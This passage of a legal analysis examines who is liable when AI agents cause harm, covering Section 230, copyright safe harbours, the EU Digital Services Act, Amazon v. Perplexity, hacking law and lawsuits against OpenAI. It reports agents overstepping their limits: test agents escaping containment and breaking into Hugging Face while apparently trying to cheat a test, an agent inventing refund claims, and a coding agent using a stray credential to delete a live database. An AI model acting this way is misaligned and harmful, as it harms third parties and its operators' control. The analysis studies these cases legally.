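Hosting providers, resellers and model vendors generally choose their customers and close accounts under their own terms, so they are not common carriers. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that even companies selling broadband access are not common carriers under federal communications law. A model vendor could fairly claim a carrier's protection only if it also accepted a carrier's duty to serve everyone, which would make it harder to ban fraudsters.

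### Immunity for other people's words

In 1991 a federal court ruled that the online service CompuServe wasn't liable for a libel in a newsletter it carried, because it hadn't reviewed the newsletter. Four years later a New York court ruled that its rival Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. Online services could therefore reduce their risk of liability by not reviewing what they carried. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided.

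A company that relies on Section 230 has to show that it provides an online service, that the claim would treat it as a publisher, and that someone else provided the content. Whether the company knew about the content doesn't matter. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a hoaxer advertised T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and gave a Seattle man's phone number. The man repeatedly asked AOL to remove the posts. The court held AOL immune even if it had been slow to remove them, reasoning that if companies could be liable after a complaint, they would delete whatever anybody complained about.

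The immunity doesn't cover federal crimes, copyright or some sex trafficking claims. It also doesn't cover claims about something other than publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The court let the case proceed because their claim was about the design of Snap's own product.

If the lamp shop sued the host, they would argue over this limit. The host would describe the 600 forms as information from its customer. The shop would reply that its complaint has nothing to do with publishing, because the host rented a machine to a thief. The shop's argument would be even stronger if the agent had broken into the shop's server, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because commands that take over a computer aren't a message to anyone.

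### Is a model's answer somebody else's content?

Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that another person or company provided. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as providing it. The lamp fraudster asked for stories about broken lamps, and the model wrote every one, so on a natural reading the vendor helped develop them. During the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting and digesting other people's content and so isn't protected. The Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on that question. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have also said it doesn't cover generative AI.

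AI companies can reply that a model produces nothing until a user asks, and that its answers draw on text other people wrote. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), an appeals court held Google immune for an automatic search extract that joined a man's name to an unrelated child abuse case. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), another court held that a company develops content only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. On that view, the model only put the lamp fraudster's lie into words.

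This reply is persuasive when a model polishes a falsehood that the user typed. It is weaker in the lamp case, where the model invented the details that convinced the shop. It is weakest when the honest refund firm's agent starts making up claims, because no person supplied the falsehood and the vendor cannot blame anyone else.

The host and the reseller are less exposed to liability than the vendor. Neither wrote the claims, so the claims are someone else's content whether a court treats the operator or the vendor as the author. An agent platform that writes standing instructions for the model, such as a script for handling refunds, is exposed more like the vendor.

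Even if a vendor lost the immunity, the victim would still have to prove that it had committed a legal wrong. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued over a false ChatGPT answer that accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected the claim on ordinary defamation grounds, including that OpenAI had not been negligent.

### Copyright's notice-and-removal bargain

Congress set different terms for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) describes the Act's four safe harbours, which limit the liability of companies that carry data, store temporary copies, host users' material or link to it. To use any of them, a company must have, and reasonably apply, a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.

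A host must also meet these conditions:

- It doesn't know about the infringing material or about facts that make the infringement obvious, or it acts quickly once it does.
- It doesn't profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
- It quickly removes material when a copyright owner sends a proper notice.

A host doesn't have to search for infringement, and courts have held that only knowledge of specific infringing material counts. The safe harbour is also optional, and a company that doesn't meet its conditions isn't necessarily liable, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) points out.

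The lamp shop can't use this law, because nobody copied anything of its own. The law would also be an awkward model for agents. Ochoa notes that companies selling internet access have no duty to remove anything, because the copying is over by the time they hear about it. Most harm by agents is also over by the time anyone complains. When the shop complains to the host, there is no false claim left to take down, and the useful step is to close the account. The policy on repeat offenders is therefore the part of the bargain worth adopting for agents.

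### Helping a wrongdoer

Fraud has no such safe harbour, so the shop would probably have to argue that a company aided and abetted the fraudster. State law usually requires proof that the company knew of the fraud and gave it substantial help.

The Supreme Court examined the doctrine in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law, because the group had used their services to recruit and raise money. The family alleged that the companies knew this and did too little about it.

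The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. A helper is liable only if it "consciously and culpably" takes part in a wrong so as to help it succeed. The companies had treated the terrorists like a billion other users, and their software recommended the group's videos like any others. The family hadn't connected the companies' services to this particular attack, and doing too little to remove users wasn't active help. The Court said a company might still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or if its help was so pervasive and systematic that it amounted to taking part in everything the group did.

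This protects the host completely until someone complains, because the host rents the fraudster the same server as everyone else. A detailed complaint gives the host specific knowledge, but the shop would still have to show that the host meant to help the fraudster. *Taamneh* interpreted a federal statute, so state courts don't have to follow it in fraud cases, though it relies on common-law principles that they also use.

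### Cox v. Sony

The Supreme Court went further in a copyright case, *Cox v. Sony*, on 25 March 2026. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address apparently used to share music illegally. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Cox said its warnings and suspensions ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified in the notices. Sony pointed out that Cox had closed only 32 accounts for infringement but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

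The Court held that a service provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, for instance by advertising its service as a way to get free music, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, and continuing to serve accounts that it knew people were using to infringe wasn't enough to prove intent.

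Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting copyright owners to two kinds of proof. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a third. In her view, knowledge can sometimes prove intent, as when someone hands a gun to a person they are certain will shoot somebody. Cox didn't know enough to show intent, because the notices identified connections, not the people using them.

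One of Sotomayor's examples closely resembles the case of a model reseller. Cox sells access to regional internet companies, which resell it to thousands of customers. Cox may know that one of a regional company's customers is infringing, but it doesn't know which one and doesn't control the company. A model vendor knows equally little about the customers of a reseller like OpenRouter. Even under Sotomayor's broader test, the vendor would probably not be liable for what one of them did. The host of the lamp fraudster's server would be more likely to be liable, because it rents that machine to a single account and would learn from the shop's complaint what the account is doing.

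Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. The Court relied on a 1984 decision about video recorders, whose maker had no further dealings with buyers after the sale. A service provider keeps dealing with its customers and can stop serving one when it learns what that customer is doing. The criticism applies more strongly to model vendors, because Cox only carried data, whereas a vendor receives each request and writes the answer.

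Copyright owners can also claim vicarious liability, which doesn't require the company to know about the infringement. It applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. An appeals court had already found Cox not vicariously liable because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. Model vendors, by contrast, usually earn more from each additional request. But the appeals court also looked for evidence that the chance to infringe had attracted customers, and customers don't choose a general-purpose model mainly to file refund claims.

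*Cox* is a copyright case, but it may have wider effects. The Congressional Research Service expects it to make AI companies harder to sue over their users' copying, and Ochoa predicts that defendants will cite it in trademark cases. Its reasoning carries over less easily to fraud. The majority was reluctant to extend a form of liability that the Copyright Act doesn't mention, but most of the law on helping a fraudster comes from judges rather than statutes.

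### Europe's graded exemptions

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives three kinds of company an exemption, with stricter conditions for those that do more with customers' information.

| Service | When it keeps the exemption |
|---|---|
| Conduit, such as a network company | It doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or choose or change what it contains |
| Cache, which stores temporary copies to speed up delivery | It doesn't change the information, follows set rules on access and updating, and quickly removes its copy once it learns that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered its removal |
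| Host | It doesn't know of illegal content or activity, or acts quickly once it does; to avoid damages, it must also not know facts that make the illegality apparent |

A conduit can keep its exemption even after a complaint, but a host can lose its exemption through the knowledge it gains from a precise and well-supported notice. No government may impose a general duty to monitor, and a company doesn't lose its exemption just for searching voluntarily and in good faith. Courts can still order any of the three to stop a violation. Losing the exemption doesn't automatically make a company liable; national law decides whether it has to pay.

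These exemptions raise the same problem as Section 230. They cover information that customers supply, and a vendor would find it hard to describe an answer its own model wrote as its customer's information. An aggregator such as OpenRouter would have trouble qualifying as a conduit, because a conduit may not choose the recipient and an aggregator can choose which company answers a request. The company renting out the server has the clearest position. It is a host, and it has to act quickly after the lamp shop's complaint.

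### Who is acting when a user sends an agent?

All these rules assume that somebody else committed the wrong, so a company that committed it directly can't use most of them. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court had to decide who is acting when a person tells an agent to visit a website.

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and includes an AI assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Amazon tried to block the assistant, then sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the trial court issued an order on 9 March 2026 barring the assistant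 from customers' Amazon accounts. The judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't given permission, even if its customers had. The order never took effect, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026).

The appeal judges struggled to find a suitable comparison. According to Stockopedia's report of the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Another judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

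On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, set the order aside. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out its reasoning:

1. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers never do so directly.
2. Sending instructions to the assistant doesn't amount to entering Amazon's computers. The user enters them, with the assistant's help.
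3. The assistant can't be the intruder either, because the law applies to people and companies, and the assistant is a tool.
4. The law also creates crimes, so courts should resolve doubts in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says no earlier decision had settled this question. Cooley contrasts the case with *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the defendant's own systems reached Facebook.

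The ruling is narrow. The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Other claims against Perplexity remain possible, and Amazon can still restrict its customers through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether clearing Perplexity leaves its users exposed to liability instead. He expects courts to examine how much each company helps its users, and to hold some companies responsible once they cross a line that nobody has yet defined.

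On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The ruling depends on the route Comet's messages take, so a new finding about how Comet works could change the result. Amazon has also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, complaining among other things that it doesn't identify itself.

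### The argument from Netcom

Internet Cases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* defends the Perplexity ruling by citing *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A critic of Scientology had posted the church's texts to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. He used a small bulletin board that reached the internet through Netcom, whose computers automatically copied his posts. The court held that Netcom hadn't itself infringed copyright, because the critic's decision to post, rather than any decision by Netcom, had started the copying. Internet Cases argues that the link between a user's decision and the result is even closer when the user sends an agent to do a particular job.

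The main counterexample is *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo's customers pressed a button to watch television over the internet, but the Supreme Court held that Aereo itself was performing the programmes. Internet Cases attributes the difference to how the systems were designed, since Netcom ran a general-purpose network, whereas Aereo built its whole system to retransmit broadcasts. On this view, a company is more responsible if it builds an agent to get around a particular barrier. Amazon alleges that Perplexity changed the name its assistant used to identify itself to websites after Amazon began blocking it, but the appeals court did not resolve that dispute.

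The two cases suggest different tests. The court in *Perplexity* first asked whose computer had contacted Amazon, while the court in *Netcom* gave less weight to who owned the computer than to whose decision started the process. For Comet, both tests point to the user. If an agent platform runs a customer's agent on its own servers, the first test points to the platform and the second to the customer.

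The *Netcom* test handles rented machines better than the other test does. The host's server contacted the lamp shop 600 times, yet nobody would say that the host filed the claims. Under the other test, a company could also benefit from changing how its agents connect to sites, even though the change does nothing for victims. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. A platform could follow this advice by running its agents on customers' computers. A victim would then see a home internet address instead of the platform's, and the agent would be harder to trace.

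Neither test works well if an agent breaks into a server that nobody told it to attack. That problem falls mainly under product liability and hacking law.

### Four companies, one complaint

Suppose the lamp shop sends each company in the table a detailed complaint, and the company ignores it. The second and third columns cover liability under American law for helping with the fraud, assuming Section 230 doesn't apply.

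| Company | US: before the complaint | US: after ignoring it | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting provider | Not liable | Uncertain: it knows which customer is stealing, but has only continued an ordinary service | Lost after the complaint |
| Authorised reseller | Not liable | Probably not liable if it can't tell which customer is responsible; otherwise uncertain | Doubtful if it chooses the vendor |
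| Relay | Probably not liable | Uncertain: hiding customers may help to prove intent | Doubtful, and lost if it secretly substitutes another model |
| Agent platform | Probably not liable, unless it designed or promoted the agent for such claims | Most exposed if it runs the agent and can read the claims | Doubtful for text that its own system helped to write |

The relay gets its accounts by deceiving the model vendor, but to hold it liable, the shop would have to prove that the relay meant to help cheat the shop. Most of the relay's customers seem to be programmers and students, so a court couldn't easily find that it had tailored its service to fraud. A relay that advertised "bulk refund claims, no questions asked" would be much easier to sue, if the shop could find its owner.

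The agent platform is the most exposed to liability because it can be on both the model path and the action path. It may have written some of the agent's instructions, and it can stop the program. A platform that only supplies software for customers to run themselves has much less knowledge and control.

### The reward for not knowing

If knowledge makes a company liable, the company may decide it is safer not to know. A model vendor that searched its traffic for repetitive claims would find the lamp fraudster, and would then have to act or risk a lawsuit. It could avoid that knowledge by deleting its customers' text immediately, but it would then have nothing to give an investigator with a subpoena or a set of canaries. Deleting text also protects customers' privacy, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a vendor does it mainly for privacy or to avoid liability.

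In Section 230, Congress dealt with Prodigy's version of this problem by making a company's knowledge of harmful content irrelevant to its liability. Companies no longer risk liability by checking for such content, but they also usually face none if they know about it and leave it up. Sotomayor argues that *Cox* has done the same in copyright, so that an internet provider can now serve every known infringer "without lifting a finger". Cox's lawyer conceded that the safe harbour would no longer do anything for companies like his.

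When a company avoids proof of something it already believes, courts usually apply the doctrine of **wilful blindness**, which treats the company as if it knew. The company must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge.

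A host that learned of a fraud from a phone call and then told its staff to stop opening complaints might meet this test, but a reseller that had never stored anybody's text almost certainly would not. The doctrine also helps only where liability depends on knowledge. After *Cox*, proving that an internet provider deliberately ignored its customers' infringement would establish only knowledge, which the Court found insufficient.

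Legislators can instead create duties that begin when a victim notifies the company. The company then can't claim ignorance, and it doesn't have to read everybody's traffic. The copyright safe harbour and the EU's rules for hosts both work this way, as does the Take It Down Act, which since May 2026 has given American platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent.

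But notices can be false, and a firm might use one to shut down a competitor's agent. Copyright law lets the customer contest a removal and penalises people who knowingly make false claims. A notice rule for agents would need similar protection, especially because closing an account does more damage than removing one file. Netcom argued in 1995 that it couldn't cut off the Scientology critic without cutting off the bulletin board's hundreds of other users. A model vendor likewise couldn't cut off one of a reseller's customers without cutting off the rest, unless the reseller supplied a code for each customer. The lamp shop would also have to know whom to notify, and it can identify the host but not the model vendor.

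Companies sometimes search without a legal duty to do so. Heim and colleagues cite child abuse material as an area where cloud companies already have legal obligations. American law requires online services to report such material when they find it but doesn't require them to look for it. Many look anyway, and the national reporting centre received about 20 million reports in 2024. But that crime is unusually repugnant, and software can recognise known images automatically. A vendor has less reason to search for dishonest refund claims, which are also harder to recognise.

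The remaining approach is to impose duties that apply regardless of what a company knows, like the FCC's ban on accepting calls from unlisted companies. A law could similarly require hosts and resellers to verify their direct customers, keep connection records for a set time and answer complaints within a day, perhaps with a safe harbour for those that also answer trace requests. A host could then be liable for leaving complaints unread, even if it didn't know what they said.

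## When does the developer or the operator answer for what the agent did?

The lamp fraudster told his agent to lie, so he committed fraud as if he had typed the claims himself. Liability is harder to assign when nobody wanted the harm, as with the honest refund firm whose agent starts inventing claims, or the OpenAI test agents that attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The victim then has five main ways to hold the operator or the developer responsible under American law.

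| Route | What the claimant must prove | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and so caused the damage | The victim |
| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused an injury or damaged property | The injured person, including a bystander |
| Agency law | The wrongdoer worked for the defendant and was acting within the scope of that work | The victim |
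| Consumer protection | A business practice was deceptive or unfair | The FTC, state attorneys general and, in many states, consumers |
| Computer crime | The defendant deliberately or knowingly got into a computer without permission | Prosecutors, and owners of affected computers who lost enough |

### Negligence

To win against the refund firm, the lamp shop would have to show that a careful firm would have prevented the false claims, for instance by checking a sample before the agent sent them. The firm may reply that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, but a claimant usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Language models are widely known to make things up, so this defence is weak for invented claims and somewhat stronger for a new kind of misbehaviour.

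Developers may argue that their rivals have the same problem. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesman as saying that the suit over the attack singled out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

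The lamp shop faces a harder obstacle because it lost only money. Courts often refuse negligence claims when nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. California's highest court did so in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), which local businesses brought after a gas leak drove away their customers. The shop would do better to sue the refund firm for negligent misrepresentation, which covers money lost by relying on a careless false statement.

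Blame can also fall on several companies at once. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a problem with a login credential. It found a key to PocketOS's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live customer database.

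If a car rental firm sued, PocketOS could blame Cursor's program or Anthropic's model, and Cursor and Anthropic could reply that PocketOS had left a powerful key where the agent could find it. All three could also blame the cloud provider for letting one key delete so much. Negligence law can divide responsibility by percentage, but the claimant still has to prove what each company did wrong, using records that the companies hold.

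### Product liability

Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. Claimants are already using this rule against chatbot developers. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes claims of defective design and failure to warn against OpenAI, each under both strict liability and negligence. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes an earlier suit in which the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who killed himself, alleges that an upgrade to ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death.

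Courts first have to decide whether an AI system is a product. Robin Feldman, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that the central question is whether AI models are more like libraries or more like active advisers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but the parties settled before trial. Agents should be easier to classify as products than chatbots are, because a program that deletes a database has done more than supply information.

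The claimant then has to prove a defect. Feldman expects courts to weigh the alleged defect against how fixing it would affect the product. That comparison is difficult for agents, because customers pay for their ability to find a way around obstacles, which is what the PocketOS agent was doing. An agent may also behave differently each time, so the claimant may be unable to reproduce the failure. In California, however, once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

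Product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses either, so it wouldn't help the lamp shop. It is also a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack, because it applies to companies that put products on the market, but OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models in an internal test.

### Agency law

An employer has to pay for harm that an employee causes while doing the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If this rule applied to AI agents, victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. But an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, because a legal agent must be a person or an organisation. The American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them.

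Courts may reach a similar result by treating the program's acts as the company's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800 for negligent misrepresentation. The refund firm would probably also fail if it blamed its agent for the false claims.

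Even if courts treated agents like employees, an employer usually isn't liable when an employee acts purely for his own purposes. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to cheat on OpenAI's test. An employee who burgled another company to cheat his own employer might well be acting outside the scope of his job. So the employer rule might not cover the cases where agents depart furthest from what their operators want.

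### The intent problem in hacking law

Most offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law, require the defendant to have accessed a computer intentionally and without permission. Victims can also sue under the Act, usually if they lost at least $5,000, but they must prove the same state of mind.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, spoke to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI incidents, the result would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's own confession (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

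The substitution matters because a company normally commits a crime through its staff. If an employee deliberately breaks into a competitor's server for the company's benefit, the law attributes the employee's intention to the company. A program has no intention in the legal sense, so there is none to attribute. Prosecutors would have to find a person at OpenAI who meant the agents to enter Hugging Face, and no evidence suggests that anyone did.

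The Act's first major prosecution was of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and crashed computers. Morris said he hadn't meant to do any damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that the government had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage. But Morris had designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had put its agents in an environment meant to contain them.

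The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* treated Perplexity's assistant as its user's tool. By that reasoning, OpenAI itself entered Hugging Face, but it would still have a strong argument that it didn't do so intentionally, so the ruling doesn't settle whether OpenAI is liable.

Lawyers disagree about whether a prosecution could succeed. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current law. The department's policy supports his view, since it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Bailey also doubts that amending the Act would help, because such laws are supposed to apply to any technology.

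Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, argues that only the first company to have such an incident can say it didn't know what its agents might do. He thinks that after a second, third or fourth, any repetition is at least "knowing". There have been several such incidents. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into the production systems of three organisations during security tests.

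Bailey has the better argument about the Act as it stands, because knowing that agents sometimes break out is different from knowing that they are inside a particular company's servers. Similarly, a haulage firm that knows its drivers sometimes crash doesn't intend the next crash. Kajunju's point is more useful in a negligence case, where past incidents would make it very hard to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. It could also support a criminal charge if staff watched agents attacking somebody and let them continue.

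The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that a rogue agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authority. Future cases are therefore also likely to lack human intent. Sokhansanj (2026) suggests in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

Ohm told the senators that the country needs new laws. He sees some chance of success under existing negligence, product liability and consumer protection law, but expects years of confusing court decisions. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The lamp shop would get nothing under such a rule, and Hugging Face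 would benefit only if it counted as critical infrastructure.

### Ferguson's two positions

Consumer protection law largely doesn't require proof of intent. The FTC can act against a practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, even if the company believed what it said. It can also act against an unfair practice, meaning one that causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the practice's benefits.

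At an event on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to describing AI agents as independent actors. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson sees such language as an attempt to shield companies from liability for results they caused. Ferguson said that if somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said it was not the time for new laws, because the existing ones should be tried first.

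Two years earlier, in 2024, the FTC had settled a case against Rytr, an AI company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented. He argued that the FTC hadn't shown the substantial injury that the law requires, and that punishing a company because customers might misuse a tool with many uses would discourage innovation. With Ferguson as chairman, the agency cancelled the Rytr order at the end of 2025.

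Both of Ferguson's positions fit the rule that whoever uses a tool should answer for the result and the supplier usually shouldn't. Rytr supplied a tool that other people might use to deceive, while OpenAI ran its own agents. In the lamp case, the same rule would make the fraudster responsible, not the model vendor.

But his comparison assumes that somebody told the tool what to do. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face or the refund firm's agent to invent claims. Ferguson's remarks in September don't settle who is responsible when a customer gives an agent a harmless instruction and it does something harmful. His rule could apply to the customer who gave the instruction or to the company that built an agent unable to follow it.

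The FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Zweifel-Keegan says it reportedly covers how companies control their agents and handle consumers' data, and how agents got out of test environments. The agency plans to seek testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

The FTC may find it easiest to bring a case over a company's own promises. Leading developers made safety commitments at the White House in late September, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC can enforce such commitments. The agency would have to prove that a company had misled people about its safeguards, but wouldn't have to prove that the company had foreseen a particular attack. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan thinks this in effect requires companies to log who authorised each task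 and what limits applied. Ferguson's conference remark isn't binding, but a company without such logs would find it hard to defend itself.

Victims probably won't recover much money through the FTC Act. They can't sue under it themselves, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the power the FTC had mainly used to recover consumers' losses.

### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system "or causes [it] to be accessed". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using Hugging Face's data and introducing a "computer contaminant" into its systems.

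The California law fits the case better than the CFAA because a company can cause access without carrying it out itself, and "knowingly" is a lower standard than "intentionally". But LASST still has to prove knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says its staff knew before the attack that agents had reached the internet without permission, but learned only afterwards that they had entered Hugging Face. A judge may have to decide which of these facts the company needed to know to be liable.

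LASST may also struggle to show that it is entitled to sue. The computer crime law lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data sue, and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious.

### What California's AB 316 changes

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. They can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

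The law stops defendants from arguing that their agent acted on its own, but it doesn't make anybody automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it or that another person was partly to blame. If the lamp shop sued the refund firm in California, the firm could still say that it had tested the agent thoroughly and never seen it invent a claim. Judges will have to separate this argument from the barred one, which may be difficult because an agent's independence is often why its operator didn't foresee what it would do.

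AB 316 also doesn't excuse the claimant from proving every part of the case. If a law requires knowledge, as the computer crime law does, the claimant has to prove that somebody at the company had it. AB 316's main practical effect may be to stop companies from treating the agent as an outsider whose decision breaks the causal link between their carelessness and the damage.

The words "developed, modified, or used" cover the developer, the operator and probably an agent platform that adapts a model. They fit a hosting provider or a reseller less well, since either may do none of these things. Those companies hardly needed the defence anyway, because they can say that the agent belonged to somebody else.

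### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case in the same court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that unreasonably endangers or disrupts the community. It makes no claims under hacking law.

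Bonta mainly alleges that the attack was foreseeable. The complaint accuses OpenAI of deliberately leaving out or removing safeguards while testing models it knew were dangerous, and of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has given investigators little beyond public information and redacted messages.

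These are allegations, and OpenAI's published account differs from one of them. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that its own staff found Hugging Face's credentials and then contacted Hugging Face.

Under nuisance law, Bonta does not have to show that anyone intended the break-in, but using that law against software tests is new. California's biggest recent nuisance win was against companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous. That paint was still on the walls when the state won, whereas OpenAI can argue that its tests no longer endanger anyone because it has strengthened its safeguards since July. Bonta replies that similar incidents have kept coming to light.

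### What the proceedings could achieve

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

| Proceeding | What it could lead to | Status in early December 2026 |
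|---|---|---|
| LASST v. OpenAI | An order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computers without permission; no damages | Filed 29 September |
| California v. OpenAI | Court-ordered changes to how OpenAI works, civil penalties and the surrender of profits | Filed 16 November |
| FTC inquiry | A lawsuit or a settlement with binding conditions | Investigation reported in late September |
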